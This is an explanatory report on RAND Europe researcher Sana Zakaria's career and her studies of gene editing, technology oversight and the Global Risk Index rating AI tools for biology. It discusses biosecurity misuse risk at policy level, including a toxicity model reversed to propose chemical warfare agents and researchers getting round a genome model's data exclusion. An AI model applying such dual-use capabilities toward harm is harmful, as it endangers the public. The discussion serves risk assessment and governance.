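# Sana Zakaria: career and research on biosecurity and emerging technology at RAND Europe

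## Who is Sana Zakaria, and how did she move from neurobiology to technology policy?

Sana Zakaria is a neurobiologist by training who leads research on emerging technology and biosecurity at RAND Europe, a not-for-profit policy research institute. She is best known for her work on gene editing, machine learning and how governments steer new technologies, and for her part in the Global Risk Index, a 2025 assessment of AI tools for biology by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. She came to these subjects after a doctorate at King's College London and posts at two British funders of health research, where she assessed what their funding had achieved.

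Zakaria's field uses several terms in specific senses. Biosecurity means measures to prevent, detect and respond to the deliberate or accidental release of harmful biological agents. Dual-use research or technology can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Engineering biology, also called synthetic biology, is the design or redesign of biological parts and organisms. An AI-enabled biological tool is a specialised AI model that predicts or designs biological molecules or systems, unlike the general-purpose text models behind chatbots. Oversight covers every way of steering a technology, from binding law to standards, guidelines and codes of conduct.

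### The laboratory at Guy's Hospital

Zakaria took her doctorate at King's College London. CSaP's *Dr Sana Zakaria*, an undated profile from the Centre for Science and Policy at Cambridge, gives her field as "developmental neurobiology" and also lists postdoctoral work at King's. ISC's *Dr. Sana Zakaria*, a profile that the International Science Council updated in September 2024, gives the field of her doctorate as "molecular and neurobiology". The discrepancy probably means little, since her 2014 laboratory paper would fit either label.

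In *Regulation of neuronal migration by Dchs1-Fat4 planar cell polarity* (2014), Zakaria, Mao and colleagues studied how young nerve cells find their way through the brain of a mouse embryo. These cells, which later control the muscles of the face, travel as a group before they settle. To do that, each cell needs a front and a back, and its front has to point the same way as its neighbours'. Biologists call this shared orientation across a sheet of cells planar cell polarity. In fruit flies, two separate protein systems produce it. Vertebrates have kept the first, but it was an open question whether the second orients their cells at all.

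The team studied two mouse proteins from the second system, Dchs1 and Fat4, and found them in opposite gradients, with one decreasing where the other increases. The neurons needed both proteins, in their own cells and in the surrounding tissue, to orient themselves and migrate. Switching off Dchs1 in a patchwork of cells, which disrupts the gradient without removing the protein everywhere, changed the neurons' orientation and migration. This suggests that the slope of the gradient sets the neurons' direction. The two protein systems steer the neurons along axes at right angles to each other. Mutations in the human versions of the Dchs1 and Fat4 genes cause Van Maldergem syndrome, a disorder with severe abnormalities of the nerve cells.

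The paper is a good match for Zakaria, although citation databases can merge people who share a name. Zakaria is the first of ten authors, with an address in Guy's Tower at King's, and the funding note lists a King's College London scholarship to "S.Z.", which suggests doctoral research. The senior author, Philippa Francis-West, still runs a group at Guy's Hospital that works on the same two proteins, according to King's College London's *Francis-West lab*.

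### Measuring what research money does

By September 2024, according to ISC, Zakaria had spent "a decade" in the public and charitable sectors. That would mean she left the laboratory around 2014, the year the paper came out. This estimate is not very reliable, because CSaP used the same round figure in a profile that looks older. Neither biography gives a reason for the move.

Her first post in the CSaP account was at the British Heart Foundation, a charity that funds heart disease research. She headed its Strategic Performance and Impact function, built an "outcomes framework" for the charity's strategy, and commissioned and carried out evaluations of healthcare programmes. She also reviewed policy on community-based genetic testing for familial hypercholesterolaemia, aiming to influence what the National Health Service (NHS) provided.

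The condition illustrates why a charity would want such a review. It is an inherited defect that raises cholesterol from childhood and causes early heart disease. According to the British Heart Foundation's *Cascade testing for familial hypercholesterolaemia*, about 1 person in 250 has it, or some 260,000 people in the UK, and most of them do not know. In principle, detection is cheap, because a doctor who finds one case can then test the patient's relatives. Early treatment with lipid-lowering drugs can bring life expectancy close to normal. The biology was largely settled, but it was still unclear who should offer the test, where, and whether the NHS would pay.

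Zakaria then became Head of Impact at the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), the UK's biggest funder of health and social care research. The Department of Health and Social Care funds the NIHR. Her portfolio included assessing the value of the national infrastructure for experimental medicine and planning how the NIHR could get the most impact out of its role as a funder.

Research impact assessment uses evidence to try to show what difference research makes outside the laboratory, to patients, policy or the economy. In *Gaining insights into a funding portfolio through publication tracking*, a 2025 paper on the NIHR's methods, analysts followed citations backwards and forwards to see where NIHR-supported work had ended up. They checked 6,361 case studies that universities had submitted to the UK's national research assessment and found that NIHR infrastructure had contributed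 to the research in 327 of them.

With an outcomes framework, an organisation instead writes down in advance what changes it wants to bring about, then tracks whether they happen. The NIHR also has one, which *Driving real-world impact from health research* (BMJ Research Forum, 2024) describes as a statement of intended outcomes and "a tool for tracking progress". More than 400 partners and stakeholders helped to develop the framework. Another impact specialist, who had earlier held an analytical post at RAND Europe, led the first two phases of its development, so Zakaria was not the only person to move between RAND Europe and research-impact work.

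The clearest record of Zakaria's thinking about all this is a commentary from her last known months at the NIHR, *Fundamental challenges in assessing the impact of research infrastructure* (Zakaria, Grant and Luff, 2021). It discusses the difficulty of evaluating clinical research infrastructure, which consists of the skilled staff, facilities and networks that many projects share. The NIHR spent £622 million on this infrastructure in 2018/19, over half its annual budget. The usual evaluation method is the logic model, a chain of "if … then" steps. For example, a grant pays for a project, the project yields a paper, a clinical guideline cites the paper, and patients live longer. A shared facility has no such chain of its own because it supports hundreds of other people's projects.

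According to the paper's note on contributions, Zakaria did the literature review and wrote the sections on the first two of its three challenges. In the first she argued that funders judge infrastructure by what is easy to count, such as papers, citations, or patients recruited. A large research centre will produce more papers than a small one, but a higher count is little evidence that the papers mattered. Worse, the same results are often credited to both the infrastructure and the individual project grants, with little attempt to separate what each contributed.

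Her second section is about when to evaluate research. Medical research takes roughly 17 years to reach patients, while NIHR awards typically run for five. She used the COVID-19 vaccines to show that even the starting point is hard to define. The vaccines arrived within about a year, but they drew on viral-vector and messenger-RNA technology that researchers had developed much earlier, and no assessment at that point could have measured its value. She proposed evaluations every 10 to 15 years against expectations agreed at the outset. She also suggested that funders might need hypothetical scenarios and "projected impact", though she admitted that UK funders did not want this kind of evidence.

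Jonathan Grant raised the third challenge and recommended trying "realist" evaluation, which asks what works for whom and in what circumstances, instead of giving a single verdict on whether a programme works. The paper is a commentary based on a selective reading of the literature. It tests none of the alternatives it proposes, and its authors wrote that they did not know whether these would work.

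Many of these methods also apply to technology policy. RAND Europe regularly produces evidence reviews and evaluations, and technology foresight uses scenarios much like those that UK funders disliked, because it has to estimate the effects of something that has not happened yet. RAND had also already worked on research impact. For the NIHR's tenth anniversary, it published an NIHR-commissioned report with 100 examples of positive change from the institute's funding.

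### From research leader to director

None of Zakaria's biographies gives the date she joined RAND Europe. She most likely joined between August 2021, when the commentary came out with an NIHR address and email for her, and 2023, when RAND published her report on gene editing and machine learning.

Zakaria was a research leader at RAND Europe in 2023 and still held that title in September 2024, when ISC updated its profile of her. An undated biography from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, EBRC's *Sana Zakaria*, calls her a research leader and "Global RAND Scholar"; it was written while the Global Risk Index was still in development. Another undated profile, *Dr Sana Zakaria* from the Cambridge centre CSaP, lists her as Senior Research Leader and Global RAND Scholar for Pandemic Preparedness. By the summer of 2026 she was Director, Emerging Technology and Resilience, according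 to RAND Europe's web page *Frontiers of Technology Hub*, which lists a publication of 16 July 2026.

Her subject matter changed along with her rank. According to her earlier CSaP profile, she led RAND Europe's biotechnology policy research, which included synthetic biology, genome editing, food systems and brain–computer interfaces. The later profile focuses on biosecurity, "broader systemic risk" and society's preparedness. Her work still drew on subjects related to her scientific training. One of her main RAND projects, on oversight, covered embryology, organoids (small lab-grown tissues that mimic organs), brain–computer interfaces and engineering biology. The first three are close to her earlier research on how an embryo's brain forms.

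### How RAND Europe works

RAND Europe is the European arm of RAND, the American research organisation. Its offices in Cambridge, Brussels and The Hague are separate legal entities, and Hans Pung leads all three. It carries out over 100 projects a year for governments, foundations, charities and companies. In a typical commissioned study, the client provides a question and a budget, and a team of researchers answers the question using a suitable mix of interviews, literature reviews, data analysis and scenario exercises.

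A RAND report with Zakaria's name on it may not show what she herself thinks. Her name means that she shares responsibility for the report, but usually not that she wrote a particular sentence. For example, *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) presents perspectives from an expert workshop in Paris. RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, held the workshop in February 2025, on the margins of that year's AI Action Summit. Seven people wrote the paper: Aurelia Attal-Juncqua, Casey Mahoney, Zakaria, Paul Khullar, Patricia Paskov, Ella Guest and Michael Simpson. The views in such a paper belong partly to the workshop participants.

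Zakaria also oversees the Europe-based team of a centre at RAND, RAND Europe's American parent. The later CSaP profile calls it the RAND AI Technology and Security Policy Center, which appears to be an earlier name for RAND's current Center on AI, Security, and Technology. The centre's page, RAND's *Staff*, lists eight leaders, including Henry Willis, who heads its work on biorisk and resilience, and Steph Guerra, who heads its work on AI and biology. Zakaria is not listed, and she seems to be a regional lead.

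### The Frontiers of Technology Hub and its clients

Zakaria leads RAND Europe's Frontiers of Technology Hub, which tracks new technologies and advises policymakers on their benefits and risks. The hub concentrates on artificial intelligence, biotechnology and quantum technology. RAND Europe also presents Salil Gunashekar, who directs an observatory on quantum technology and society, as a leader of the hub.

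The hub also publishes on topics other than biosecurity. Of its three most recent publications in July 2026, only the one on the costs and benefits of screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA in the European Union was plainly about biosecurity. The other two were about AI agents that let novices carry out cyberattacks and about pooling Europe's computing power to train AI models.

The hub's client list is similarly broad. RAND Europe names two directorates of the European Commission, the European Parliament, several British government departments, the Research Council of Norway, the OECD, the Novo Nordisk Foundation, Microsoft and Salesforce, among others. The page does not link any of them to Zakaria personally.

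Her own projects involved fewer organisations. Wellcome, the health research charity, backed the oversight study. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which the hub's page lists under "Private Sector", was her partner on the Global Risk Index. According to EBRC, she also worked with the UK Ministry of Defence on bioattribution, the tracing of a biological agent to its source, and led an evaluation of PATH-SAFE, a British pilot programme for genomic surveillance.

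### Advisory roles

Outside RAND, Zakaria sits on a scientific expert group that advises on the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons. EBRC does not name the group but says its remit covers compliance and verification, international cooperation and assistance, and a mechanism for keeping up with science and technology. Verification is the hardest of these because the convention, unlike the treaty on chemical weapons, has no inspectorate, and the same equipment and cultures can be used in a vaccine plant or a weapons programme.

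Her link with the International Science Council, a global body of scientific academies and unions, appears looser from the public record. The council's website profiles her among the people involved in its work, but that alone does not establish that she holds an advisory post there.

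## What did her studies of gene editing and technology oversight conclude?

Zakaria was the first author of two large RAND Europe studies of how governments guide new biology. One, from October 2023, is about gene editing and machine learning. The other, written for the research charity Wellcome and dated December 2024, surveys the oversight of four technologies. In both, her teams concluded that rules lagged behind the science and that countries should coordinate more. In 2023 they also judged which policy approaches had worked, but those judgements are less reliable than their description of the field.

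### Gene editing meets machine learning

Gene editing alters an organism's DNA by inserting, replacing or deleting part of it. Machine learning, the branch of AI in which software finds patterns in data, can make the editing faster and more precise, for example by predicting where CRISPR, the best-known editing tool, will cut efficiently with few unintended changes elsewhere. *Machine Learning and gene editing at the helm of a societal evolution* (2023), by Zakaria and six colleagues, looked at what the US, the UK, China and the EU had done about each technology and the combination of the two.

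The team began with a horizon scan, a systematic search for recent developments. Five researchers coded 124 articles, and the team described 66 technologies that combined the two fields. They rated each technology's readiness from 1, a basic principle, to 9, a proven product. The average was 4.4, roughly the stage at which a technology works in a laboratory, and none scored above 6.

Next they built timelines of landmark policies and inventions in the four places and sorted the policies into four types. A pre-emptive policy restricts a technology before it has been seen to cause harm. A proactive policy weighs harms and benefits in a continuing discussion with scientists, a reactionary one follows a controversial incident, and a legacy one extends older rules to cover the new technology. The database searches covered only English-language sources from 2018 onwards, a serious limitation given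 that one of the four places was China. They also interviewed 14 specialists.

The last step was a seminar game about the year 2045. From a list of 58 "drivers of change" the team picked seven, such as the pace of innovation and the state of geopolitics, and combined them into three scenarios:

- **Unrestrained innovation:** rival powers race each other, and several have biological weapons that target genetic traits.
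- **Innovation lags behind demand:** a warming world badly needs edited crops, but progress is slow and the worst-hit regions go without.
- **Innovation goes underground:** strict treaties push the work into a black market, with organ farms and secret clinics for billionaires.

On 5 July 2023, 13 experts met online for three hours. They formed teams for the US, China and Europe, and each team proposed policies for 2023 that would work in all three futures. The teams then read each other's proposals and could revise their own.

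The US team wanted to regulate finished products rather than the process used to make them, and to be able to make a medical countermeasure on demand. The China team sought growth, genetic data and control of supply chains. The Europe team put safety and fair access first. These priorities are close to the stereotype of each power, and the China team's moves reflect only what the invited experts thought the Chinese government would want.

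In a less predictable proposal, the US team argued that even rival governments could share a "knowledge bank" of biosecurity measures, because no government gains from terrorists or a cult having a biological weapon. The knowledge bank became one of the study's nine recommendations, but the team's more concrete call for mandatory screening of gene synthesis orders did not.

Zakaria and colleagues called the whole exercise a "small-scale pilot study" and warned that other experts might have chosen different drivers.

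### Caution in one field, competition in the other

According to Zakaria and colleagues, gene editing and AI had very different policy histories. Gene-editing policy was mostly precautionary, and its milestones were spread over decades. They included Britain's embryo law of 1990, the US ban on federal money for embryo research in 1996, and the EU's directive on genetically modified organisms in 2001. AI policy came in bursts and focused mostly on investment and growth. China published a national strategy in 2017, followed by the EU in 2018, the US in 2019 and the UK in 2021. The team interpreted this as a chain reaction driven more by geopolitics than by progress in the technology.

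After the scientist He Jiankui brought edited human embryos to term in 2018, China temporarily banned research on human gene editing, and the World Health Organization later outlined a governance framework. In AI, by contrast, governments mostly responded to a rival's progress by spending more. According to the team, the responses differed because gene editing intervenes in human bodies, whereas AI had long had few uses that could obviously hurt anyone.

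This seems right as a broad description. The causal claim is weaker, because a strategy published a year after another country's is not necessarily a response to it. The "reactionary" category is also very loose. The team defined it as covering responses to controversial incidents, but applied it to the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, a US programme to support semiconductor manufacturing.

The team's least supported conclusion was that the proactive and pre-emptive efforts in gene editing were "successful" and the approach to AI less so. They had measured no outcomes for either. Three pages later, they credited the lack of pre-emptive AI regulation with "immense opportunities for societal progression". They recommended a mixture of styles, which is probably sensible but doesn't follow from the timelines.

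### What has dated

The team found almost no policy on the combination of the two technologies. The closest case was AI in medical devices, where regulators had tended to approve only algorithms that stay fixed after approval. This finding became dated within a week of the study's publication on 23 October 2023. On 30 October, President Biden announced an executive order on AI that called for a study of the biosecurity risks of AI combined with biotechnology, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025).

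The chapter on AI is now mostly out of date. It presents GPT-4, the image generator Midjourney and Gato, a DeepMind system that could perform about 600 tasks, as the state of the art. The team even listed artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at any intellectual task, among current technologies. In a footnote, they reported one interviewee's view that only an expert in biology could use the models of the day to develop a biological weapon. That view was about the models of 2023 and can't be applied to current ones. The readiness scores are out of date for the same reason.

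The study's opening page contains an error that its age does not explain. The team wrote of the "demonstrable use" of ChatGPT in "generating biological weapons", but cited a 2022 paper on an experiment that took place before ChatGPT existed and produced only designs for toxic chemicals. As a test, a small American drug company had reversed the rule in a model that screened out toxic molecules. Within six hours the model proposed 40,000 harmful candidates, including known chemical warfare agents. RAND later described the experiment correctly in *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology* (2024).

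### Regulating the data

The central recommendation was to regulate both "upstream", before a technology has any particular application, and "downstream", at the point of use. Upstream rules could control hardware for machine learning and access to data for gene editing. Downstream rules are still necessary because nobody can foresee every use of machine learning and gene editing together.

Zakaria and colleagues argued that oversight should focus mainly on data, because hardware and software change faster than any regulator can adapt, while classes of data probably don't. For instance, a rule about who may obtain certain genetic sequences would not need rewriting every time a better model came out. Both technologies also depend on data, so a single control would cover both.

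The team named the shortage of good, connected datasets as a main barrier to progress, so the study's proposal to tighten access to data could hold back the medicine and crops they hoped for. Much of the data is already public. Three of the big sequence databases, in the US, Europe and Japan, exchange their contents every day, and no regulator can recall copies that people have downloaded. The team acknowledged "wildly different views" on access but didn't say which data to restrict or who should decide.

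They also recommended that governments and international bodies develop standards for commercial products and services, as a basis for later agreements. The Europe team in the game had favoured technical standards because it doubted that existing biological weapons law was workable. Other recommendations were to hold public dialogue and train people in both fields.

The team proposed matching the type of policy to the technology's maturity. Governments would start with pre-emptive limits while a technology is untested and move to proactive rules once it works in the laboratory. When it reaches real use, they would rely on older frameworks and quick reactions. A major change in the technology would restart the cycle. The team admitted that this was a simplification and suggested testing it in a controlled setting first.

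### The case for cooperation

In RAND's *Nations Must Collaborate on AI and Biotech* (2023), a commentary timed for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Zakaria and Marler used the study to argue for international cooperation. They wrote that new technologies often combine in a policy vacuum, which international organisations have a record of filling. For example, the study found that the 2016 guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research became the default for scientists in all four places. But such bodies have little influence unless national governments are willing to listen. Zakaria and Marler argued that scientists can help create that willingness by talking to the public, publicising the issues and connecting policymakers with international bodies. They cited a public dialogue on embryo editing that the University of Cambridge had commissioned. They also discussed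 on a podcast how to get evidence about AI and gene editing to policymakers.

The commentary argues for cooperation more confidently than the research behind it. Its title warns that nations must collaborate "or be left behind", and the text says the researchers had "clearly identified" this. In the study's game, teams chose a mixture of cooperation and competition, and the Europe team doubted that cooperation was feasible. The first recommendation even says that international competition "need not always be viewed as negative". The argument for cooperation may well be right, but it is mostly the authors' judgement.

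### Too optimistic, or posthuman?

The sharpest criticism came from the Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group. Its *AI and Human Gene Editing* placed RAND Europe on the optimist side of the AI debate and called RAND "all in favor of heritable human genome editing", meaning edits that children inherit. As evidence, it quoted a line about the EU using the Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on biomedicine, to "push the agenda" of strict regulation on its members. It also criticized the study for omitting a finding that 70 countries prohibit heritable editing.

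The text doesn't support the main charge, since none of the nine recommendations would loosen the rules on embryos. The team reported, without objecting, that an international committee had judged the technology not ready for use in embryos, and they credited precaution with largely preventing harm to health and the environment.

The critics' objections to the tone and the omission are stronger. The team called European rules on modified organisms "onerous and cumbersome", and wrote that the EU had in effect banned modified crops largely "without scientific justification". More seriously, their table comparing the four jurisdictions has a single column for human health, in which the UK, the US and the EU are all "highly regulated". This combines treating a patient's own cells, which many countries allow, with altering embryos for pregnancy, which many forbid. An annex does record a European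 ban on modifying the genome of descendants, but it seems to list the Oviedo Convention as two treaties, one under its popular name and one under its formal name. The convention is also a treaty of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU.

The scores in that table came from the Genetic Literacy Project, a website that later sided against the critics in this dispute. In December 2023 it republished their text under the title *Center for Genetics and Society advances techno pessimist argument* (2023). Some of the optimism was also deliberate. In *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology*, Marler said that talk of existential risk was necessary but "can also overshadow the opportunities". Zakaria was more open about the outcome and asked of the two fields, "Do they grow into something bigger and better? Or something worse?"

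The Sociable's *Gene editing, AI could indicate 'start of posthumanism era'* (2023) wrongly attributed the phrase quoted in its headline to a "futuristic scenario". The phrase comes from one of the US team's five proposals, which was to fund research that would raise everyone to a common baseline of good health, and it appears in none of the three scenarios. The Sociable did report the warning that the scenarios were not forecasts, but it also linked the proposal to Marxist theory and socialised healthcare, for which the study gives no basis. Zakaria and colleagues were partly responsible for the confusion, because they repeated the phrase in their own summary of the game and never explained what they meant by posthumanism.

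### Mapping the rules for Wellcome

Wellcome wanted to know what rules, laws and guidelines already existed for engineering biology, human embryology, organoids and neurotechnology, which covers devices that read or alter nervous system activity. The review also covered AI and data platforms as themes that cut across all four. Wellcome calls the review "first-of-its-kind", although it had commissioned RAND Europe before, for *Oversight of emerging science and technology*.

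According to RAND's *State-of-play and future trends on the development of oversight frameworks*, the researchers used desk research, interviews and scientometrics (the statistical study of scientific publications). They also weighed strengths and weaknesses and collected expert judgements online. The results appear in two reports, one on the technologies and one on their oversight.

Sixteen short overviews cover the UK, the US, the EU and international forums, presumably with one per technology for each of the four. Because these dominate most debates on governance, the team added 12 case studies of mechanisms elsewhere, chosen for their different cultural and social settings. The report on oversight by Zakaria, Howard and colleagues (2024) lists a lack of specific rules first among its key findings.

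The study ends with eight priorities. In RAND's summary, they are:

1. Draw process maps that show people which oversight mechanisms apply to them and how these connect.
2. Build equity into every part of oversight.
3. Find practical common ground between countries.
4. Coordinate efforts to reduce risk internationally.
5. Support and scale up new kinds of oversight.
6. Involve the public early in designing the rules.
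7. Adapt the rules as the technology changes.
8. Plan for developments that have not happened yet.

Several of these recommendations repeat those from 2023 in more general terms, but none covers control of data, the boldest idea in the earlier study. The process map is the most useful addition, because it addresses a problem that researchers have even when plenty of rules exist. The rest are hard to disagree with, but in headline form they don't settle what to do when, for example, involving the public slows adaptation.

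Brain organoids, which researchers grow from stem cells, are a good test. Lancaster University's *Governance of neural organoid research at risk of falling behind the science* explains that they are valuable because living human brain tissue is hard to study. According to Stanford's *2025 Asilomar Conference on Oversight of Neural Organoids* (2026), researchers now connect several organoids into "assembloids" and transplant the tissue into animals, where it connects with the animal's brain and influences its behaviour.

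Existing rules were written for embryos, animals and patients, and a brain organoid in a dish is none of these. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* concluded that it falls into a regulatory gap even though it consists of human cells. A British laboratory that grows organoids from human tissue supplied by a tissue bank and implants them in rats would deal with the bank's conditions at one stage and animal-research rules at another, but would have little specific guidance for the work in between. A process map would show the laboratory where the gap is, but not what to do there.

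That requires decisions about substance, on which the Nuffield Council on Bioethics went further. It called for coordinated guidance, continuing review, and work to establish whether there are "red lines" that the science should not cross. Its *Neural organoids Report Recommendations* also addresses international alignment by recommending that tissue banks refuse material to foreign projects that UK law would not permit. These proposals fit the priorities on adaptation, public involvement and international alignment, but that doesn't show that the council took them from RAND Europe.

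Wellcome uses the review to urge governments to act. It argues that countries can align existing and new rules so that research proceeds safely and under proportionate controls. No regulator is known to have used the review. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics names Wellcome among the funders that should pay for public engagement on brain organoids.

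## How does the Global Risk Index rate AI tools for biology, and how far can its results be trusted?

In January 2026, Zakaria presented the Global Risk Index in a webinar for the Asia Centre for Health Security, an academic think tank. She began by arguing that biology needs its own index because biological tools call for different safeguards from the large language models behind chatbots. Her slides, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026), have no other name on them, so this argument is easier to attribute to her than anything in the index itself.

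### Why chatbot safeguards do not fit

A company that runs a chatbot can train it to refuse dangerous requests and can filter its answers. Many biological tools take in a molecular sequence and return a prediction or another sequence, so there is no plainly worded request to refuse. Zakaria complained that existing AI governance developed around language models, with their filters and refusals. She argued that the main danger with biological tools is that the wrong people develop new biological capabilities faster, and that misinformation and persuasion are hardly a concern.

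Many of these tools need only modest computing power and open datasets, so export controls on advanced hardware may not affect their developers. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, however, calls it "an open question" how well computing power indicates a biological tool's risk. The two publications agree that research groups in many countries make biological tools. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced language models, so GovAI expects self-regulation to work less well for biological tools.

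Zakaria also argued that nobody can recall a tool after an open release. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, includes an example. The developers of one genome model left viruses that infect humans out of its training data as a precaution, but other researchers later showed that they could get round this. The case counts against the 2023 study's proposal to regulate access to data, because withholding data from the model was not enough. It supports Zakaria's point, but a language model that anyone can download can't be recalled either, so this part of her contrast is really between open and closed release.

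She also said that the boundary between biological tools and general AI is blurring, and the risk changes when someone connects a biological tool to a general-purpose model that can plan and automate the work. This has already begun, with Chan and colleagues reporting that Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, independently designed new proteins that bound their targets in experiments. If chatbots can do such work, their safeguards matter for biology too, so her argument is best read as a case for extra safeguards.

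### From over 1,100 tools to 57

The index came out in September 2025. The bibliography of *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether AI models refuse dangerous biological requests, credits the index to Toby Webster, Richard Moulange, Barbara Del Castello, James Walker, Zakaria and Cassidy Nelson. Moulange and Nelson had already worked on the subject for RAND Europe's partner, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, in Smith, Rose and colleagues' *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*.

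The team wanted a picture of the most advanced tools and a repeatable way to assess them. They began by defining eight categories:

1. Viral vector design (vectors are modified viruses that carry genes into cells, for example in gene therapy)
2. Protein engineering
3. Small biomolecule design
4. Genetic modification and genome design
5. Prediction of pathogen properties
6. Immune system modelling and vaccine design
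7. Prediction of how hosts and pathogens interact
8. Experimental design, simulation and automation

Their search found over 1,100 tools from 76 countries. Zakaria gave the total as 1,131 and Chan and colleagues give it as 1,107, but the difference does not affect the ratings. A speaker at a panel in February 2026 mentioned a RAND study and gave a higher total of "more than probably 1,500", according to Digital Watch's record of the panel, *Advancing Scientific AI with Safety Ethics and Responsibility* (2026).

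The team made a shortlist from this pool, then picked 57 state-of-the-art tools from 24 countries to rate. It chose them because they were advanced, so the results can't be generalized to the thousand or so tools it didn't rate.

The team scored each of the 57 tools on misuse-relevant capability, meaning what it could contribute to deliberate harm, and on maturity and availability, meaning how developed it is and how easily people can obtain it. The team then combined the two scores into one rating, so a powerful tool that its developers keep to themselves should rate lower than an equally powerful one that anybody can download.

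### Thirteen red tools

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports the ratings as colours, while Zakaria's slides describe them as levels of action. Together they give this result:

| Rating | Meaning | Tools | Share of 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | High concern, action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber | Case-by-case follow-up, consider action | 15 | 26% |
| The rest | No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

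The most quoted figure is that 61.5% of the red tools (8 of 13) are fully open source, so anyone can obtain and run them. The decimal place is misleading, because the figure would have moved by almost eight percentage points if the team had judged one tool differently.

Availability counts towards the index's rating, so open tools are more likely to be rated red. A high share of open tools among the red ones is therefore partly a product of the scoring, and doesn't show that developers are especially careless with dangerous tools.

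Whether the more dangerous tools are harder to get is a better test than the combined rating. Chan and colleagues report no correlation in the index between misuse-relevant capability and accessibility, which suggests that developers generally did not base release decisions on how dangerous a tool was. With only 57 tools, though, the analysis could easily have missed a weak relationship. Chan and colleagues also report that 47 of the 57 tools (82.5%) had at least one open-source component. That is a looser standard than "fully open source", so the figure isn't comparable with the 61.5%.

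The findings about growth are more reliable because they rest mostly on counting. All eight categories were growing rapidly. According to Chan and colleagues, developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research, so the ratings will date quickly.

### What an expert score can show

Zakaria described the index as a way to choose tools for deeper assessment, which might involve, for example, "interactive, computational" work. This implies that the raters mainly judged each tool from what was known about it, without running it on test tasks. That is reasonable for triage, because a government with few specialists can't investigate over a thousand tools, and asking the same questions about each one is better than focusing on whichever was most recently in the news.

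A red rating is much weaker evidence about real-world harm. As Chan and colleagues point out, harm also depends on who uses a tool, what they know and intend, and whether they have a laboratory and materials. The index rates the tool and leaves out most of these factors. It doesn't give the probability of an attack, and a tool with twice the score of another isn't twice as dangerous.

Neither score counts benefits. According to RAND, several red tools have functions such as predicting mutations that may help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. But during the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used AI to predict immune escape and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. A health agency might want more people to have such a tool and a security agency fewer, and the rating is not enough to decide which of them is right. A red rating is a reason to look more closely at a tool, but not nearly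 enough to justify a ban.

The scores also cover misuse but not accidents, which are part of biosecurity too. The Atlantic Council's *It's not just misuse* (2026) argues that accidental releases are already a serious vulnerability while AI-enabled research is expanding. A well-meaning laboratory could have an accident during work based on the output of a tool rated amber, or of one rated as needing no action.

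The index's most serious limitation is that it sorts tools into eight categories and rates them one at a time, although Zakaria warned in her own talk that static categories miss risks at their boundaries. In the web version of its industry brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum warns that combining biological tools with AI agents, which can carry out long tasks by themselves, may create capabilities that are not apparent when either system is evaluated alone. A tool that needed a skilled operator in 2025 could deserve a higher rating in 2026, even if the tool itself has not changed, because an agent can now operate it.

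### Should the tools have names?

The index doesn't identify the 57 tools publicly. The clearest account of what this costs is Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues' *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (2026), which five researchers produced for a hackathon in April 2026. They wanted to know whether American and British rules cover the tools that worried the index's authors. They chose protein engineering because, by their account, it had the most tools in need of immediate action. (This may only mean that the final set contained many protein tools.)

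Without the names, they had to build a substitute list of 361 protein engineering models from a dataset by the research group Epoch AI. They could assign 103 of the models to a country, including 42 to the US and 11 to the UK. They admitted that the list lacked some of the most influential models, because Epoch AI had classified them as general-purpose or left them out. They then reviewed 18 laws, policies and guidelines and found no enforceable requirement that applies to an AI-generated protein design before anyone makes physical material from it.

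That conclusion is plausible and doesn't depend much on which tools were on the list. The paper is a quick proof of concept and isn't always accurate about the index. For example, it refers to four remaining tool categories after protein engineering, when there are seven.

Manlangit and colleagues interpreted the secrecy as a deliberate precaution and also withheld the tools' names, since a list of capable tools next to a list of gaps in the law could serve as "a roadmap for misuse". This is a good reason to withhold the names from the public, especially since 8 of the 13 red tools are free to download.

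But secrecy makes the results harder to trust. An outside biologist can't argue that the team scored a particular tool too harshly, and nobody else can score the same 57 tools to see whether the answers agree. Because the index rests on judgement, agreement between independent assessors would be some of the best evidence for its results. The team could get it by showing the list to a few outside reviewers in confidence. A neighbouring field has a precedent. *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025* (Tessa and Anemone, 2025), a newsletter on catastrophic biological risks, carried a report that a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to hazardous data for a study of how well screening software detects AI-designed proteins.

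### Has the evidence caught up?

Less than a year before the index came out, Peppin and colleagues reviewed research on two ways AI might raise biological risk: language models could help with information and planning, and biological tools could help to create something new. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), they found that the studies were at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in method and transparency. They concluded that the systems of the time posed no immediate risk.

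Their conclusion about risk applied to the AI of 2024, which is now far behind current systems, but their criticism of the evidence remains more relevant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that controlled studies and new benchmarks suggest AI can give substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, but that larger studies are needed to confirm this.

Chan and colleagues found that AI helps mainly with digital tasks. In a randomised study of 153 people, access to language models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether novices completed a set of laboratory tasks. In a 2026 study of computer-based tasks, novices with a language model were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The gap between how much AI helps with digital and physical work may be narrowing. In another experiment, a laboratory robot assembled DNA by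 following AI-written instructions, and the sequences were as expected.

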